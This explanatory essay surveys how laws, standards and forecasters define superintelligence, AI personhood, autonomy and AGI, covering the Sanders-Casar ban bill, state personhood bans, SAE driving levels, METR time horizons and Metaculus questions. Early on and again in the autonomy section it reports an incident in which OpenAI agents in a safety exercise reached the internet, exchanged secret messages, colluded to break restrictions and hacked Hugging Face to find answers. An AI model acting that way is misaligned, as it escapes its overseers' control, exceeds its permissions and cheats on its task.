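Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing today. The bill's sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in the research. People could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

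Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill would probably not affect a program that only predicts protein structures. But it could ban a general-purpose model that helps biologists, because the same model may also be able to help hackers, and a single trait is enough for the ban to apply.

The sponsors have a reason for starting the ban before AI reaches superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the incident began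 as a safety exercise, and the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents were dangerous but not superintelligent by most people's definition, so a ban that began only at superintelligence would not have covered them. Sanders's office adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

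This is a good argument for intervening before superintelligence arrives, because a false negative could be impossible to correct afterwards, but a weaker one for criminalizing possession of a precursor system. In the sponsors' own summary, a new federal agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which assumes that someone will have built systems with those capabilities and that the agency can deal with them without prosecution.

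Casar wants to ban systems "too powerful to control", but the two definitions describe ability and don't mention control. The hypothetical successor is illegal however well its developer controls it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) opposes the ban as too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking", and prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre's version would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. These terms are no more precise than the bill's, but they make control part of the criterion, and in unclear cases the developer has to wait for approval, with no jury involved. Marcus also objects that a permanent ban would leave the United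 States behind, an objection that better drafting wouldn't resolve.

### Vagueness and a 20-year sentence

The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and what they call "the corporate death penalty" for companies. Such a long prison term makes unclear wording a constitutional problem.

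The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that this makes a criminal law "void for vagueness" if it is so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or that police, prosecutors and juries can apply it more or less as they please. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Workers in any area earned a range of wages, and nobody could say where a locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" has a similar defect, because it also covers a range and the bill's summary doesn't say which point in that range counts.

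Courts tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is civil. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that the consequences of a mistake are less severe, and that businesses can often ask regulators what a rule means before they act. A court might therefore uphold a fine for an unregistered superintelligence under wording too vague to support a prison sentence.

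*Johnson v. United States* (2015) bears most directly on the precursor clause. A federal law imposed a 15-year minimum sentence on some repeat offenders whose earlier crimes included ones with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine how each crime would ordinarily be committed and then decide whether that imagined case was risky enough. The Court found that these two uncertainties together made that clause void. To decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, a court would likewise have to guess what future system might develop from the current one and how likely that has to be. But the Court also said it wasn't casting doubt on laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. Deciding whether an existing model exceeds human performance in most domains is more like applying those laws, so the main definition may be safer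 than the precursor clause.

A defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers generally can't argue that it is vague as applied to other people, as the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The two main complaints about the bill are that it is too broad, which is a reason for legislators to vote against it, and that it is too vague, which is a reason for judges to strike it down. These complaints are in tension, because the more plainly the bill covers today's leading models, the harder it would be for their makers to argue that they had no warning. The strongest vagueness challenge might come from a university laboratory whose model speeds up some AI experiments a little.

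A vague law can survive a court challenge if prosecutors must prove that defendants knew what they were doing, since people who know they are breaking the law have had fair warning. But as Reason points out, the bill's criminal penalties also cover recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A researcher trying to make AI better at research knows that the model may acquire a forbidden trait. The new department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing tests in advance, much as Hart's agency works out a "fair rate" for each industry. Courts tend to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, so without such tests they could take "human" to mean the best human in each field. That would protect defendants but also allow systems that the sponsors meant to ban.

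### A new name for the same technology

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. According to Roll Call, President Trump had said the week before that he would stop calling the technology artificial because the word "makes it sound fake".

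The order replaces the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing definition, whereas Carnap's explication usually keeps a word and makes its meaning more exact. A program that sorts an agency's mail can now count as "Super Intelligence" in a federal document if it meets that definition, although it couldn't meet any clause of the bill's definition. If Congress passed the bill, the government could lawfully buy "Super Intelligence" while prosecuting people who built "artificial superintelligence". A court would have no difficulty, because it would apply each law's own definition. Trouble is more likely in contracts, speeches and guidance that use the term without defining it.

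### Declaring that AI is not a person

Legal personhood does not require a human mind. Corporations are legal persons that can own property and go to court, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017. A legislature could in principle do the same for an AI system, but several American states have passed laws that rule it out.

Idaho acted first, in 2022, with a single sentence providing that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not be granted personhood in the state. In 2023, North Dakota changed the general definition of "person" in its code, which includes organizations and government agencies, to exclude AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The exclusion also applies to other state laws that rely on the general definition. Utah's 2024 statute prohibits governmental entities from granting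 or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

None of these laws includes a test that an AI system could pass or fail. A chimpanzee, a lake and a language model have very little in common except that they aren't human, so the lists can't reflect a view about any particular mental ability. Environmental campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes probably did as much to prompt these laws as AI did.

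Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood. They could not marry a human or another AI system, serve as a company's director or manager, or own property, including intellectual property. The people who own, develop or use AI systems would remain responsible for any harm the systems caused. A legislature can decide who may marry or own property, but declaring AI systems nonsentient would not change whether they can feel pain. The declaration could still prevent a court from hearing evidence on the question. The bill's definition of AI applies regardless of labels such as "artificial superintelligence", so more capable systems would not be exempt.

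Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, filed for the 2026 session, would also deny legal personhood to any AI system, without setting a test for which systems might qualify.

### Inventors and authors

Courts have reached similar results under statutes written without AI in mind. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two patents and named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court noted that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, as the Supreme Court had held about another statute, and that the Patent Act elsewhere refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". The judges said they therefore did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

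Copyright was harder, because the Copyright Act doesn't define "author". Thaler had listed another system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the appeals court in Washington concluded from the rest of the Act that an author must be human. Under the Act, authors can own property, have a surviving spouse and children, sign documents and form intentions, and their copyright normally lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years. The Act treats machines as tools that authors use. Thaler replied that a company can be the author of what its employees write. The court answered that the Act says only that the employer is "considered" the author, a word Congress would hardly have needed if companies were already authors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

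Both courts applied a criterion that is very easy to check, whether the named inventor or author is human. They did not decide how much a person must contribute when AI does most of the work, which matters far more often than whether a machine can be the sole named inventor or author. The *Perlmutter* court mentioned Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and left such machines for Congress and the Copyright Office to consider when they exist.

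### Consciousness and the bundle of rights

Researchers have proposed criteria based on a system's properties. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. Four come from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. These indicators are specialised modules that work in parallel, a limited-capacity workspace that information must compete to enter, a broadcast of the winning information to every module, and a way for the workspace to call on the modules one after another during a complex task. An assessor looks for these features in how the system works. What the system says is poor evidence, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

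A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness, but there is no set threshold. Butlin, Long and colleagues found no strong candidates among the AI systems of 2023, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists reject.

A legislature that adopted this list would have to choose a threshold, decide which theories to trust, and explain what consciousness has to do with legal personhood, since corporations are legal persons but aren't conscious, and dogs are almost certainly conscious but aren't legal persons. Consciousness seems much more relevant to whether people may mistreat a system than to whether it can sign a contract.

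*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, rather than as a status that depends on a single property. Societies can grant the parts of this bundle separately. Maritime law offers a precedent. A creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself and have a court seize it, even when the owner is abroad or hard to identify, without the ship gaining other rights, such as the right to vote. Similarly, a law could make an AI agent answerable for its contracts, backed by assets that a court could seize, without settling whether it is conscious.

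This approach replaces one contested question with several smaller ones that have clearer purposes, but each still needs a criterion. For example, before an agent can be held to a contract, somebody has to decide whether two copies of it are one party or two, and whether it remains the same party after its developer retrains it. A company could also shift claims it should pay onto an AI "person" with too little money to pay them.

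### What a declaration leaves open

The state declarations are easier to apply than either proposal, and their results are more predictable. A judge in Idaho doesn't need expert witnesses on global workspace theory, and a developer can't win personhood for a product by training it to ask not to be shut down. The laws also make it harder for a company to blame its AI for an injury, since something that isn't a person can't be a defendant. Many people would accept the risk of wrongly denying personhood to an AI, at least while they think it very unlikely that any existing system deserves it.

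But the laws barely address which duties people might owe to AI. Animals are on the same lists in all three states, yet cruelty to animals is a crime there. If a legislature came to believe that some AI systems could suffer, it could likewise protect them without calling them persons.

It's also unclear how much the laws would prevent. If Utah let a claimant sue an AI agent the way creditors sue ships, a court would have to decide whether this single feature amounted to "legal personhood". Ohio's bill would leave less doubt because it treats specific powers separately, as Leibo's bundle does, and denies each one.

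The difficult borderline cases may be more about what counts as "artificial intelligence" than what counts as a "person". If engineers could one day copy a human brain into software, memories included, the copy would have a better claim than any language model to be someone, and it isn't obvious whether it would be an artificial intelligence or a human in a new form. Company law raises a less remote case. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that under some American statutes a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave, so that the company had no human members. The program would not be a legal person, but it would in effect control the property and contracts of a company that was one. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers addresses this arrangement, but Idaho's one-sentence provision does not.

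## Scales and measures of autonomy

Almost anyone would say that a program running a company with no human members was autonomous, but most systems are harder to classify because they can work without people in one respect and depend on them in another. A car may steer itself but need its driver to watch the road. A chatbot may solve a problem that would take an engineer days, but only after someone types a question. Legislators, car engineers, military officials and AI researchers have each picked one of these respects and called it autonomy.

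### The EU definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it lists no levels, and in practice the phrase is a yes-or-no test that is very easy to pass. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only some reasonable independence from human action. A program has enough if a person supplies the input and the program produces a result that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, so a spam filter qualifies. The test excludes machines that work only under full manual control.

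Much ordinary software would pass too, so another part of the definition must distinguish AI from other software. An AI system must also infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The guidelines therefore exclude database queries, standard spreadsheets, and a forecast that simply uses last week's average temperature for tomorrow.

The guidelines also suggest excluding a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through the possible moves, assuming each side plays its best. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, worked largely this way. It chose every move without human help, yet it might not count as an AI system under the guidelines, while a spam filter does. The guidelines are inconsistent about this, because elsewhere they list search methods among the techniques that make something AI.

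The treatment of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that banks have long used to score borrowers, could matter more because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up "well established" methods of this kind, and treat many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. They leave unclear whether a bank's old scoring formula counts as an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission plans to update them as new cases arise, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

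Wrongly excluding a system from the Act's definition of AI is more serious than wrongly including one. Even the Act's prohibitions don't apply to an excluded system, whereas wrongly including one has little effect because the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems.

### Who drives the car

Terms like "Level 2" and "Level 4" for cars come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The standard divides driving into parts and records who is responsible for each.

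| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
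| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly, even when the car is driving without mistakes. At Level 3, the driver can look away until the car alerts them to take over.

A road test can't show whether a car is designed to drive without the driver's supervision. An inspector can see that the car stopped for a cyclist, but not whether the manufacturer meant it to do so without the driver watching. J3016 therefore bases the level on the manufacturer's design intent. Under this rule, a prototype designed to drive without anyone's supervision is Level 4 even while a safety driver sits at the wheel during testing.

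Tesla's Full Self-Driving can drive a car across a city, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights, but Tesla classifies it as Level 2 because the driver must supervise. California's rules on autonomous vehicles started at Level 3. Companies that tested such vehicles needed a permit, and had to report collisions within ten days and file yearly counts of how often the automation disengaged. In letters from late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-driving feature was Level 2 and would remain so on final release. Its customers' driving therefore stayed out of those reports, while Waymo, which was developing driverless taxis, had to file them.

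The department accepted this at first. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argued that Full Self-Driving was a Level 4 prototype, since Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said for years that the cars would drive themselves. This is a good argument under J3016's definitions, but it depends on which of a company's statements reveal its intent, and Tesla had told its customers and its regulator different things. The department also accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and an administrative judge agreed in 2025.

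The levels are a poor guide to what a system can do. In 2023 California let Mercedes-Benz sell Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that drove only on certain freeways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's system handled far more situations but was Level 2, because Tesla, unlike Mercedes, had not accepted responsibility for watching the road. Recording who has that responsibility is sensible for deciding who is to blame after a crash. It is a worse basis for deciding which crashes must be reported to a regulator, because a manufacturer can avoid reporting by leaving the responsibility with its customers. The federal road-safety regulator largely solved this problem in 2021 by also requiring reports of serious crashes at Level 2.

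### Who picks the target

The US Department of Defense uses a narrower test in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An armed drone could take off, navigate and land by itself without meeting this definition, as long as a person chose what it fired at.

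The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since around 1980, meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires with no further command. A sailor can stop it, but the directive still counts such "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous because the sailor does not choose the target.

The same missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. If a crew fires a homing missile at a particular ship, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself. If the crew fires it into an area to look for any ship that fits a profile, the missile selects the target and is autonomous. Under the directive, a missile that finds its target only after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it likely to encounter only what the crew selected.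 Land mines also seem to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, since they go off without a further decision by the people who laid them, but the directive excludes them by name.

The definition determines which weapons need extra review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base. Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

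The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which is a standard in the same sense as Hart's "reasonable care". American officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A captain who switches on the Phalanx because a missile attack is likely may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves each shot. A fixed rule that a person must approve every target would be much easier to check, but it would make the gun useless against a missile that arrives in seconds. Because the directive's wording is flexible, outsiders can rarely show that a weapon breaches it.

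### How much people hand over

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known for its levels of AGI, also proposes six levels of autonomy. These describe how people use a system, which the paper treats separately from how well and how broadly the system performs.

At Level 0, a person does everything without AI. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for minor parts of a task, such as checking grammar. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising documents, but only when asked. At Level 3, it is a collaborator that works with the person as an equal. At Level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while the person gives guidance or does some of the smaller tasks. At Level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

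The autonomy scale from Morris and colleagues roughly measures how much people permit an AI system to do, so the same language model can be a consultant for one person and an agent for another. According to Morris and colleagues, greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which one people should choose. For example, if a teacher banned AI from an essay assignment, the right level for that classroom would be 0, even if any current model could write the essay.

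Level 5 is less clear than the others because it could describe either how much freedom a system has in practice or how much it can responsibly use. In 2023 the paper listed the level as not yet unlocked, and predicted that it would probably require an AI better than 99 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. It also assumed that a Level 5 agent could act as people want without constant oversight and would know when to consult them. The OpenAI agents that broke their restrictions in July 2026 worked for nearly two weeks without anyone stopping them, but they lacked those qualities, so they were at Level 5 only in the first sense. Anyone who wrote this scale into a rule would have to specify which sense applies.

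### How long a task the AI can do

The evaluator METR instead relies on measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the human time as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. It then runs the model six times on each task, with suitable software tools and a limit on tokens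 and time, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50 percent horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1, or a 50 percent chance.

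METR put the 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^k = 4, which gives k ≈ 0.81. Together with the 50 percent horizon, k determines the chance of success at any other task length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
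|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80 percent horizon is more than five times shorter because the curve slopes gently. Length is only a rough guide to what GPT-5 finds difficult. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length predicted success better, the two horizons would be closer together. With k at 3, for example, the 80 percent horizon would be 86 minutes.

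An employer who can't easily check the work should care more about the 80 percent figure, and perhaps about a much stricter one. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish figures at that level because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and broken tasks would affect the results much more.

### What happens when the long tasks run out

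The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough. If it solved every task in the set, the best-fitting curve would never fall to 50 percent. By early 2026 METR was close to that problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is only slightly above the horizon of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five hours.

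METR knew least about the length of the long tasks. Even after expanding its task set in January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A separate experiment, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, illustrates how much a shortage of hard tasks can distort the result. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on questions the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the fitted time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with lengths of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

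*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR replaced its task set in November 2026 with one that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

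The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

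The hours aren't an even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What a week-long horizon leaves out

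METR's tasks have complete instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but very different horizons in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

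*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from the projections, which estimate METR horizons from a general capability index rather than from METR's own tests. But we would also expect a gap that wide if real work is messier than METR's tasks, because METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks. This gap is a good reason not to read a horizon of "a working week" as a week of an employee's job.

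The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can finish, based on how long the task takes people, rather than how long the AI can work unsupervised. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "two-hour" task may take a model only half an hour. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, even if a model works through them alone for days. Every model in METR's tests works without human help, including the weak ones with short horizons.

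### One system, several answers

| Measure | What it records | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition | Whether the system has any independence from manual control | How the system works |
| SAE levels | The division of labour between driver and car | What the manufacturer intends |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human control over the choice of targets | What the weapon can do once someone activates it |
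| Morris and colleagues' levels | Permission, or how much people hand over | How people use the system |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task the AI can complete | Tests against human times |

GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, but if a lawyer uses it only to summarise one document at a time, it is a consultant, Level 2 of 5 on the scale of Morris and colleagues. The Phalanx, by contrast, is an autonomous weapon under the directive, although its whole task lasts seconds and it can't do any of the software work that METR tests.

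A law that put special duties on "highly autonomous" systems would need to specify which kind of autonomy it applies to. A threshold based on time horizon would cover the lawyer's model, which does nothing until asked, but exclude the gun. A threshold based on permission would exclude the model for now, but the lawyer could bring it over the threshold in an afternoon, without changing its time horizon, by connecting it to the firm's email and bank account and no longer checking what it does.

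## How forecasting questions define AGI

A forecast about AGI can't rest on one ability, because AGI is defined by its breadth, whereas a law can regulate one kind of autonomy and ignore the others. Forecasters have mostly defined AGI with lists of tests, and a system counts as AGI when it passes all or enough of them.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The best-known list of conditions is in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus. A single system has to meet all four conditions, which are supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

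The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize. In that contest, judges held typed conversations with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver medal. The contest has ended, and Metaculus annulled a separate question about it, but this condition requires only a test of the same type. Metaculus's administrators take that to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

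The system must also score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. The designers wanted a test that word statistics couldn't solve. Statistical methods have done far better than anyone anticipated, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*.

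The third condition requires the system to score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages. Only about a quarter of candidates do that well, so "easily" is an exaggeration. The question originally required the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders could hardly have checked this, and Metaculus has since dropped it.

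Finally, the system must learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Programs that did well at the game before 2020 had typically played for the equivalent of a year or more.

Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. But a developer could meet it by fine-tuning one large model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game, without making the model much more general.

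### Three conditions out of four

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said AI had met three of the four conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

The count is generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored less than 78 percent on Winogrande, the set of schemas that Metaculus suggests, though current models should have little trouble reaching 90. The best evidence for GPT-4.5 is a 2025 experiment in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a persona, and 36 percent without them. The judges were students and paid online participants,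 not people with practice at unmasking chatbots.

The 2023 forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that this condition was the hardest of the four because it was the only adversarial one. That may still be right, since nobody seems to have publicly tested a 2026 model against expert judges who were trying to identify it as a machine.

whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested an OpenAI agent that works a computer through its screen and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. Even if a newer model succeeded at Montezuma's Revenge, it would be debatable whether it had learned the game from "just visual inputs", because guides to the game are all over the internet and a language model could know the map before it started to play.

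In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The range may begin in the past partly because some forecasters hadn't updated their predictions. But forecasters can also reasonably put some probability on past dates, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if it is judged successful only later. A model already on sale may be able to meet every condition without anyone having run the tests.

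### The harder list

In August 2020, Metaculus opened a second question, about the first "general AI system", with conditions that at least some humans can meet. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists all the conditions. The table compares the conditions of both Metaculus questions with what AI systems had done by late 2026.

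| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Loebner-type Turing test | Passed in a short form with ordinary judges |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | Almost certainly within reach |
| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | Met |
| Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours | No accepted demonstration |
| **General AI** | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known formal test |
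| Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions | No known formal test |
| MMLU, 90% on average | Met |
| APPS interview-level problems, 90% at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but no known formal test of a current model |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and models have scored above 90 percent on it since 2024. Metaculus's AGI question originally required both a minimum average score on MMLU and at least 75 percent in every subject. By March 2026, only the average requirement remained, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The change was sensible, because Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked the benchmark in 2024 and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly could have failed the subject requirement. But people who forecast before the change were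 answering a slightly different question from those who forecast after it.

APPS is a collection of programming problems from 2021. Leading companies now use harder tests and rarely publish APPS scores, so the forecasting question's APPS condition may stay formally open long after it stops being difficult to meet.

The car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, and the system may use whatever robot arms it needs. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler tasks. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) describes tests at Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded, in which Claude had to get a four-legged robot to carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do them at all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, took under ten minutes to complete every task except repositioning a ball. In the yearly survey *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich reports on a system from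 the robotics company Skild that learns from video demonstrations. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 66 percent on the company's own measure of success at each step, against 9 percent for a comparison system. Building a model car takes a great many steps, and a part glued on backwards can spoil later ones.

In early 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was September 2032 in March 2026 and 8 November 2030 in late October 2026, when the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was therefore slightly later than in early 2025, despite more than a year of very fast progress in coding and mathematics. That would make sense if forecasters expect assembling the model car to be the last requirement met, though the group of forecasters also changed over that period.

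In a third Metaculus question, forecasters expected 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for a "general" system. This order is odd, because a superintelligence could presumably assemble the toy Ferrari that the general AI question requires. Medians of separate questions can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the forecasters probably didn't all understand the terms the same way.

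Under both lists, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can meet the criteria is enough, so nobody has to run the tests. The question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can settle doubtful cases by majority vote, and Metaculus has since set up Resolution Councils for disputes. The developers' statement does have to concern the criteria. In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested people would look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment AGI arrived, but both Metaculus questions stayed open.

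### The arithmetic of a list

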